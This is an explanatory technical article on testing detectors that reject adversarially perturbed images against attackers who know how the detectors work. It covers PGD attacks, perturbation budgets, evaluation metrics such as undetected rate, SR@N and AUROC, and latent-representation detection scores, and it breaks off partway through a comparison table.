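# Testing detectors that reject inputs against attackers who know them, and when such attacks are forced into meaningful changes

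## Classifiers that can refuse an input, and attackers who know how they do it

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. It outputs one of those labels even if the image shows something not on the list, or if someone has altered it to mislead the classifier. Some designers therefore add a detector, which scores each input and rejects it if the score crosses a threshold. Many detectors compute the score by comparing the network's internal activity on the new input with its activity on examples it has already processed.

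An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Researchers run the same search to test the defence.

### Small changes that alter the label

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding an invisible pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the label it got from GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier. The pattern changed no value in the image by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest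 step an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, moving each value by 0.03 shifts the sum by about 9, though no single value changes much. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the finding from particular networks to most convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

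An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, called the target class.

### The perturbation budget

If an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a bus, the label "bus" would be correct and wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), under a stated measure of distance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that this limit assumes a small change under the chosen measure does not change the image's true class.

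The most common measure is the maximum-change norm, written L∞, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108.

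The Euclidean norm, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image change by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is about 1.74. Within the same limit, the attacker could instead turn one black pixel white and change nothing else.

Neither norm measures what people see. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attackers a "highly limited" model of real threats, but they keep the model because it is exact, and because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. It also matters a good deal for detectors that changes of 8 steps, spread over a whole image in the right pattern, could add up to something that a person would notice or even read as a different object.

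### Projected gradient descent

The standard search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed as a general-purpose attack. PGD uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction to change each colour value so that the loss rises fastest. Under the maximum-change norm, the attack runs as follows.

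1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising.

Each round replaces x with Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))), where y is the correct label. For example, if a pixel's red value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, a random start might put the value at 105. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Under the Euclidean norm, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation at once. A targeted attacker lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.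 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the search until it settled, which took between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers with a simple loss and no detector, so it may not carry over to systems where the attacker must also evade a detector.

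The same group used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images generated afresh during training. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, still classified only 46% of attacked images correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that many researchers turned to detecting attacked images because classifying them correctly was so hard.

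### Why a designer would look inside the network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The list that an inner layer computes for an input is called the input's latent representation. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) explains that the first layers typically pick up shapes and colours, later layers combine these into parts of objects, and the last layer produces the prediction. Images that the network processes in similar ways have representations that lie close together, so a designer can measure how far a new image's representation lies from those of the training images.

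The obvious alternative is to use the network's final output, a set of class probabilities that sum to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest of these probabilities as its score, but also showed that this probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. The problem is worse with adversarial examples because, as Papernot and McDaniel point out, a network often gives the wrong label of an attacked image a higher probability than it gave the right label of the clean one. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) trace the problem to inputs that lie far from all the training data and also far from any boundary between classes. The network labels these inputs confidently even though no training image supports the label.

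A network's inner layers can expose that lack of support. Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a panda so that the network outputs "school bus". The nearest training images should still be pandas in the early layers and become buses only in the later ones. Papernot and McDaniel find the nearest training images at every layer and trust the prediction less when their labels disagree. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) builds on this idea using the representations of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. These representations shift under perturbations that people cannot see, and they shift further as the perturbation budget grows.

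An old objection to this approach comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who observed that researchers often treated distance between representations as a rough measure of how different two images look. Adversarial examples show that this measure is flawed, since two images that people cannot tell apart can have representations that fall among those of different classes. An attacker who can change the label by changing pixels can also move the representation. The open question is how far the attacker can move it and how much the image must change as a result.

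### Three tasks that papers often merge

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs unlike the data that the classifier learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that these are mostly images from classes missing from the training data, such as a house number shown to a network that has learned only animals and vehicles. The image is unaltered, but none of the network's labels is correct for it. Adversarial example detection means spotting images from known classes that somebody has altered. Robust classification requires the network to label such images correctly, so refusing them is not enough. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a further case, in which an attacker targets the OOD detector itself by perturbing an unfamiliar image until it passes as familiar, or a familiar one until it passes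 as unfamiliar.

Detectors built for unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images can fail on attacked ones, although early results suggested that one method could handle both. Lee and colleagues used one kind of score for both tasks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it caught 90.9% of images from an unfamiliar collection in one test and 95.8% of images from a strong attack in another. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) later tested 16 OOD detectors on adversarial examples. One of its measures amounts to the chance that a detector ranks a random clean image as more normal than a random attacked one, so random guessing would score 50%. Against PGD with a budget of 4/255, on a standard network for the large ImageNet collection, 12 of the 16 scored below 6%, which means they almost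 always ranked the attacked image as more normal. A likely reason is that PGD keeps altering the image after the label has flipped, which leaves it deep inside the wrong class.

The score of Lee and colleagues was one of two that did well in that test, at 99.95%. It fell to 49% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label. None of these attacks took the detectors into account.

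Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size up to ε yields a classifier robust to perturbations of size up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. Such an image exists, because the clean original lies within that distance. Any accepted image the search finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector by assumption accepts only correctly labelled images. The search is far too slow to run in practice, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built.

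### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it; some papers call such attacks defence-aware. Attackers also differ in whether they have access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A white-box attacker has them and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker does not, and may instead train a substitute network and attack that, since adversarial examples tend to work on other networks as well. The two distinctions are independent, since an attacker may have every parameter of the classifier and be unaware of the detector, or know the detector's design and have no parameters at all.

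Carlini and Wagner showed how much an attacker's knowledge of a detector can matter. They tested several detectors, including a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this network caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector. When they attacked the retrained network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average Euclidean change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

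One reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. This allows secret random numbers drawn for each input, but not a secret detector design. They also argue for testing against a knowledgeable attacker even when no real one exists, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. White-box testing has become the most common form of evaluation, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate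 of robustness.

Researchers who build detectors now generally accept that they should test them against attackers who know how they work. *USAD* (2026) reports a white-box PGD attack on classifier and detector together, and *GraphRectify* (2026), which concerns detectors that read internal representations, includes detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation. Running an adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is secure, though. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen defences it studied, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive attacks. As Athalye and colleagues note, one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

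### Corrected, rejected or deflected

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the possible outcomes of an attack using a handwritten 0 that an attacker wants the network to label as 8. The network may still output 0, in which case it has corrected the attack. The detector may flag the image and reject it. If the system accepts the image as an 8 while people still see a 0, the defence has failed. The attack is deflected if the attacker has to make the image look like an 8 to people as well before the system accepts it as one. The paper presents a defence meant to deflect attacks, using a design called a capsule network.

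Deflection changes how testers should count an accepted attack. The tester's software records a success because the image started as a 0 and the network labelled it an 8, but people looking at the altered image also see an 8. Papernot and McDaniel reported something similar for their nearest-neighbour method, where adaptive attacks often had to alter the meaning of the image to change the prediction. Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the altered photographs that beat the ten detectors they tested remained visually indistinguishable from the originals. An attack's success rate therefore doesn't settle the main question about a detector, which is whether it stops the attacker or changes what the attacker must do to the image.

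## Stating what the detector must withstand and how to count failures

Before anyone can test the claim that a detector is "robust", its designer must state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and may change, and how many clean images the detector may wrongly reject. For example, the designer might consider the CIFAR-10 test images and an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier and the detector and may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The designer sets the detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean images and claims that at most 10% of attacked images will be both misclassified and accepted by the detector. An attack that succeeds on 11% of the images would refute this claim.

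### Three things an attacker may want

Most studies assume that the attacker starts from an image of a known class, such as a cat, and succeeds if the detector accepts the altered image and the classifier gives it a wrong label, such as dog.

A different attacker starts from an out-of-distribution (OOD) image and alters it until the detector accepts it. No label fits such an image, so acceptance alone counts as a failure. Lorenz and colleagues write that slight changes are enough to get such images past many OOD detectors. Even adversarially trained defences that resist attacks on images of known classes struggle against this attacker, so a good result against the first attacker is little evidence that a detector will withstand the second.

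The third attacker wants the detector to reject a normal image, so that the system stops doing its job. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may not know how to react, and a person may have to step in. A stricter threshold hinders the first two attackers but helps this one, so a designer who tests against only one goal can improve that result by making the detector more vulnerable to another.

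### Robust accuracy with detection

The standard measure for the first goal treats the classifier and the detector as one system. Write f(x) for the system's output on an image x, which is either a label or ⊥, meaning "rejected". Under the definition that Tramèr uses in his theorem linking detection to classification, the system is robust on a clean image x with correct label y if it meets two conditions:

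1. f(x) = y.
2. f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every image x′ within distance ε of x.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean test images that are accepted with the correct label and that no allowed attack can turn into an input accepted with a wrong label. Rejecting a clean image therefore counts as an error, so a detector that rejects 5% of clean images can score at most 95%, and one that rejects everything scores 0%. If only accepted wrong labels counted as errors, a detector that rejects everything would score 100%.

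The second condition covers every allowed change, and no tester can try them all, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues run several attacks and count an image as lost if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different 20% of the images, 40% of the images count as lost.

Another gap in the definition is that rejecting a clean image counts as an error, but rejecting the same image after an invisible change does not, so the measure misses the third attacker almost entirely. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem on CCAT, a defence that rejects images on which the network has low confidence. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, the attacker could force a rejection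 with a change no larger than 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255.

They propose choosing a fraction α between 0 and 1 and counting rejection as an error for changes up to αε, but not for larger ones. Setting α to 0 gives robust accuracy with detection, while setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, which requires the system to label every altered image correctly. A plot over all values of α shows how soon a defence starts to reject images that it could have classified. In the MNIST test, raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased CCAT's error rate from 24.5% to 99.4%. The error rate of the paper's own defence, which rejects an image if a search of nearby images finds one with a different label, rose only from 9.6% to 9.7%.

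### The undetected rate and SR@N

Studies of detectors often report the true-positive rate, the share of attacked images that the detector rejects. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, object that a detector need not catch an attack that failed to fool the classifier. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accepting those images is not an error, but it lowers the detector's true-positive rate.

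Qin and colleagues proposed the undetected rate instead, which is the share of attacked images that are both misclassified and accepted. In the notation above, it is the share for which f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥. For a targeted attack with target class t, it is the share for which f(x′) = t. In one of their MNIST tests, an attack that ignored the detector made three networks misclassify every digit, a success rate of 100%. The undetected rate was 19% for a capsule network and 28% and 63% for two conventional networks.

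An undetected rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a designer can lower the undetected rate by rejecting more images of every kind. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) includes the false-positive rate in the name of its measure, SR@N (success rate at N), which is the share of targeted attacks that get the target label and go undetected when the threshold rejects N% of clean images. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the attacked images got the target label and the detector caught none of those, or that all the attacked images got the target label and the detector caught 6%.

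They chose 5% because many earlier papers had used it. They also report SR@50, a deliberately extreme case in which the system rejects half of its normal inputs. One detector they attacked looks for disturbed patterns between neighbouring pixels. With a budget of 0.01, the attack on their version of it reached an SR@5 of 98.8% and an SR@50 of 54%, so no acceptable threshold would have made that detector effective.

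### Setting the threshold on held-out clean images

To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the designer runs the detector on clean images, sorts their scores from least to most suspicious, and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile. With 1,000 images, the threshold falls between the 950th and 951st scores.

These images must not have been used to train or build either the classifier or the detector. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, and a detector that compares inputs with stored training images would measure a distance of zero for each of those images. Training images would therefore look less suspicious than new images. A threshold set on them would be too low, and the detector would reject more than 5% of clean images in use.

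The images used to report results are also unsuitable for choosing the threshold, because the designer would be adjusting the detector to the images that are supposed to test it. Attacked images are even less suitable, because a threshold that separates clean images from one known attack is fitted to that attack, and the next attacker will use another. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on the last 1,000 images of each test set and measured robustness on the first 1,000.

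Even a properly chosen threshold will slightly miss the intended 5% false-positive rate. With 1,000 held-out images, chance will often move the true rate by half a percentage point or more, and occasionally by more than 1.4 points. With 200 images, the error is more than twice as large. The tester should therefore measure the false-positive rate again on the test images and report it beside the undetected rate.

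The meaning of the rate also depends on which clean images it covers. Qin and colleagues (2019) reject 5% of all validation images. Chen and colleagues reject 5% of those that the classifier labels correctly (1% on MNIST) and let the detector reject many of the others. Two detectors with a 5% rate may therefore reject different shares of normal traffic.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Most of the OOD detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested did badly on this measure.

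A detector in use has one threshold, and an attacker who knows that threshold needs only to score below it. Suppose the threshold rejects 5% of clean images, and the attacker alters each image until its score falls just under the threshold. The detector then catches none of the attacks. But nearly 95% of clean images still score lower than the attacked ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95, which most readers would take for a good result.

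The same gap appears without an adaptive attacker. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images at their default threshold. The detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 on one part of the data but caught only 12% of the generated images, because it scored almost all images, real and generated, below the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors for language models can have a high AUROC and still miss almost all attacks of some kinds at a false-positive rate of 5%.

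AUROC is still useful for comparing how well two detectors rank the same images, especially before a threshold is chosen. Work on OOD detection often also reports performance at a single threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. If that rate is also near 95%, the detector rejects normal inputs about as often as anomalies.

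### A worked count

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 clean images through a system and the detector rejects 50. The tester then attacks 1,000 images. The classifier mislabels 900, of which the detector rejects 700 and accepts 200.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Attack success against the classifier alone | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Share of mislabelled images that the detector rejects | 700 / 900 | 77.8% |
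| Undetected rate | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The undetected rate is also the SR@5 if the attack was targeted and all 900 mislabelled images got their target label. Calculating SR@50 would require a new threshold. On the same attacked images, SR@50 could not exceed 20%, because a stricter threshold accepts no image that the present one rejects.

The classifier still labelled 100 of the attacked images correctly, and the counts do not include how many of those the detector rejected. The true-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The AUROC is far less certain because it also depends on the detector's performance at every other threshold. Given these counts, it could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.99.

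Calculating robust accuracy with detection requires matching each attacked image to its original. If the attacked images came from the same 1,000 clean ones, 200 of them fail the second condition of the definition and 50 fail the first. The two groups may overlap completely or not at all, so between 200 and 250 images fail, and robust accuracy is between 75% and 80%. This range assumes the classifier labelled the other 950 clean images correctly, which we can't tell from the counts. Errors on those clean images or a better attack could lower robust accuracy below 75%.

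### The label that nobody checks

Every measure of attack success here assumes that the attacked image has the same correct label as the original, so the perturbation budget must rule out changes to the image's true class.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They attacked an adversarially trained classifier that had no detector, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those attacked images. For 727 of them, at most one of the four labellers gave the original class, and no person gave it with confidence. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier. Leaving out the 727 images raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

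Only three people, all from one team, labelled the images, but the loss of recognisable content was too common for a few odd images to explain. The loss may also be worst for the strongest defences, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacked images fooled people more easily when the target network had been trained to resist attacks.

The count of failures can be too high or too low. If some of the 200 accepted attacks in the worked count were deflected, the undetected rate of 20% overstates the real failures. If an image has changed to show something else and the system keeps the original label, the system is counted as correct when it is wrong. These cases cannot be told apart until people relabel the images.

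## Choosing how the detector measures similarity

A detector can catch an attacked image only if the attack changes what the detector's score measures, so an attacker can freely change anything else. Scores differ in which layers of the network they use and in what they compare those layers' outputs with.

### Scores from the network's output

The last layer of a classifier computes one unbounded number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) into probabilities, and the simplest detector takes the largest of them as its score:

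s(x) = max_y exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The detector rejects an input x if s(x), the maximum softmax probability, is at or below a threshold. This score works better than its reputation suggests. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 95%. But a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. *Igeood* (2022) notes that softmax outputs are usually "spiky", with almost all the probability on one class, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to separate.

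Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 give a top probability of 99.5%, and so do logits of 6, 0 and 0. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The two examples have energies of about −10 and −6. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so a detector that rejects everything above −8 would accept the first and reject the second.

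Neither score uses the inner layers. An attacker who keeps raising the logit of a wrong class also raises the top probability and eventually lowers the energy. Past a certain point, continuing the attack makes both detectors rate the image as more normal.

### Distance to the class means

Lee and colleagues measure how far an input's latent representation, written h(x) here, lies from the average representation of each class. They compute a mean μ_c for every class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how widely representations spread around their class mean in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

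d_c(x)² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Under this distance, a step counts for less in a direction where the class varies more. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances 4 and 1, and the class mean is (0, 0). The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, so its distance is 2. The point (0, 4) has a squared distance of 16/1 = 16, so its distance is 4. A threshold of 3 accepts the first point and rejects the second, though both are 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Lee and colleagues use the negative squared distance to the nearest class as their score, so the two points would score −4 and −16, and the threshold would be −9.

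The attacker can use the same formula to work out which inputs the detector accepts. With a threshold of 3, those inputs fill an ellipse that extends 6 units from the mean along the first axis and 3 along the second.

The method assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud, all with the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue that this is plausible because a classifier built on such clouds has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax output, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes as support for the assumption. But that test only checks which class mean is nearest. A detector also depends on how far each cloud extends, and a class can have the same mean and variances as a single cloud without forming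 one. If half the training images in the example had a first coordinate of −2 and the other half 2, the variance along that axis would still be 4. The point (0, 0) would get a perfect score although no training image lies near it.

The score has a more serious gap for attacked images, because it measures distance to the nearest class, even if that class is wrong. A cat image whose representation lands on the mean for dogs has a distance of zero.

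Two additions improved the score in the original tests. The first changes the input slightly to raise its score, then measures the score of the changed input. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The second combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The plain score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, the first addition raised this to 92.3%, and both together raised it to 96.4%. The maximum softmax probability caught 32.5%. The first addition requires the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which a white-box attacker also needs.

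### The labels of the nearest neighbours

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the layer-by-layer label check of Papernot and McDaniel, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It takes the k nearest training images at each layer, and the nonconformity of a candidate label j is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of the k neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j)

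The method then compares this count with the counts for held-out clean images and their correct labels. The support for label j is the share of those images with a count at least as high. The system outputs the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

For example, four layers with k = 75 give 300 neighbours. An attacked image of a 6 might have 180 neighbours labelled 5 and 120 labelled 6, so the nonconformity of the label 5 is 120. If 30 of 750 held-out digits have a nonconformity of 120 or more, the system outputs 5 with a credibility of 4%, and a threshold of 10% would reject the image.

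Credibility dropped on unfamiliar inputs as intended. On images of typed letters, a digit classifier's average top probability was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. The method also recovered many correct labels when the attack did not take it into account. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, the plain digit network had 0.7% accuracy and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had 94.4%. Under a repeated gradient attack similar to PGD, the method's accuracy was only 16.8%. The small change made by Carlini–Wagner probably leaves the early layers almost unchanged, so most of the neighbours there still have the original label.

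The score depends on the labels of an input's nearest neighbours, not on how far away they are. An input far from all the training images would therefore get high credibility if its nearest neighbours' labels happened to agree.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack that alters an image to match the first-layer representation of an image from another class. It changed the prediction for 19.6% of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and for 70% of house numbers with a budget of 0.1. They describe the resulting images as ambiguous or as showing the new digit, so many of these attacks would count as deflected.

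A better attack on handwritten digits weakens that conclusion. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced each neighbour's yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of its distance, so that gradient descent could move the image towards many training images of the wrong class at once. With the perturbation limited to only 0.2, this attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while an attack that copied the first layer's representation reduced it only to 88.9%.

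Rejecting predictions with a credibility below 10% would still let 28% of these images through and would lower accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was would probably get more images through.

Whether the images changed meaning depended on the norm. Under a Euclidean limit, the attack often altered a digit's shape, such as by thinning the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5. Under the maximum-change limit, it spread the change over the whole image and usually left it readable as the same digit. Both papers rely on their authors' own reading of sample images, without labels from other people. Still, the maximum-change result is good evidence that the method does not always force a meaningful change.

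### Training the comparison itself

The representations that a classifier learns are not designed for measuring distance, so some designers train an extra component for the purpose.

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, by Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, trains a second network to recognise the surroundings of an attacked image. It keeps a reference set of clean images and attacked copies of them. For a new input, it does the following:

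1. Find the input's five nearest reference images in the last hidden layer, then the neighbours of those neighbours.
2. Connect the input to every image found.
3. For each pair i, j of the other images, compute A = 1 / (1 + exp(−t·d(i, j) + θ)), where d is the Euclidean distance between their representations, and connect the pair if A reaches a cutoff. Training sets t and θ.
4. Give the graph and the representations to a graph network, which labels the input clean or attacked.

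The detector can therefore learn that a region contains attacked images even if the labels there agree. What it learns depends heavily on the attacks in its training data. It reached an AUROC of 91.4% on CIFAR-10 when trained and tested on PGD, but 63.1% when trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack instead.

Its score was 84.4% against an attacker who knew the method but had no access to the detector's parameters. The attack pushed the image's representation away from the attacked examples in the graph, but never followed the gradient of the graph network's output. This setting is not white-box by the usual definition, though Abusnaina and colleagues call it that, so a stronger attacker could well do better.

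*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) instead trains the space in which the detector looks for neighbours. Small encoder networks compress the output of an adversarially trained classifier's early layers to 10 numbers for handwritten digits or 100 for house numbers. Part of their training uses pairs of images. If D is the distance between the two compressed representations, the loss is ½D² for a pair from the same class and ½·max(0, 1 − D)² for a pair from different classes. This pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes at least one unit apart. The detector then counts how many of the ten nearest training images have a different label from the one the classifier predicted.

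Zizzo and colleagues attacked the whole system with a version of PGD that also pulled the image towards the centre of the wrong class in each encoder's space. On handwritten digits, 4.4% of the attacked images were misclassified and accepted, at a false-positive rate of 2%. On house numbers, the figure was 48.7%, at a false-positive rate of 10%. The detector contributed little to the good result on digits, since the adversarially trained classifier alone labelled 92.7% of the attacked digits correctly. On house numbers, adding the detector raised the share of attacks stopped from 28.9% to 51.3%. Aiming for the class centre is also cruder than necessary, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, wherever they are.

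Both designs require a choice of layer. Zizzo and colleagues found that later layers added little. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, an encoder on the first layer caught attacks on 76.4% of the images, a second encoder raised this to 82.1%, and a third to 84.4%. They explain that an attacked image looks more like the target class in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues likewise found that early layers often separated clean images from attacked or unfamiliar ones better than the last layer. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) report in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors grows much steeper in deeper layers. The Latent Neighborhood Graph uses only the last hidden layer, where the effect of a successful attack has had the most layers to build up.

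### Reconstruction error

Another way to test a representation is to rebuild the image from it. A second network, the decoder g, takes the representation and outputs an image, and the score is the squared difference from the original:

r(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

A decoder trained only on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. It may also help detect an attacked image whose pixels still show a cat but whose representation is now close to those of dogs, because the decoder will then produce something more like a dog.

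A small perturbation by itself raises the reconstruction error only slightly. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 adds about 3 to the squared difference if the reconstruction stays the same and its existing errors are unrelated to the perturbation. If clean images usually have errors between 20 and 40, that increase is too small to detect. The detector therefore relies on the reconstruction changing when the representation does. A decoder flexible enough to copy almost any image, including any perturbation, would give almost every image a low error.

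The reconstruction error is also differentiable, so an attacker can reduce it while changing the predicted label. Zizzo and colleagues tried adding a reconstruction term to their encoders' training and dropped it because a white-box attacker could easily optimise against it. Capsule networks address part of the problem by rebuilding the image from only the predicted class's representation.

### Sixteen detectors and attacks that ignored them

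The broadest comparison of these scores is the 16-detector study by Lorenz and colleagues. All 16 detectors are post-hoc, meaning that a designer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the large ImageNet collection and a 200-class subset of it, with three network designs. They attacked each classifier in four ways, none of which took the detector into account:

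- PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet
- FGSM, which takes a single gradient step within the same budget
- DeepFool
- masked PGD, which changes one random patch of the image without limit and leaves visible marks

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for five of the scores. The nearest-neighbour detector here measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image and ignores labels. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

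| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool | ImageNet, masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44 | 87 | 4 | 61 | 22 |
| Energy | 40 | 85 | 0.1 | 64 | 11 |
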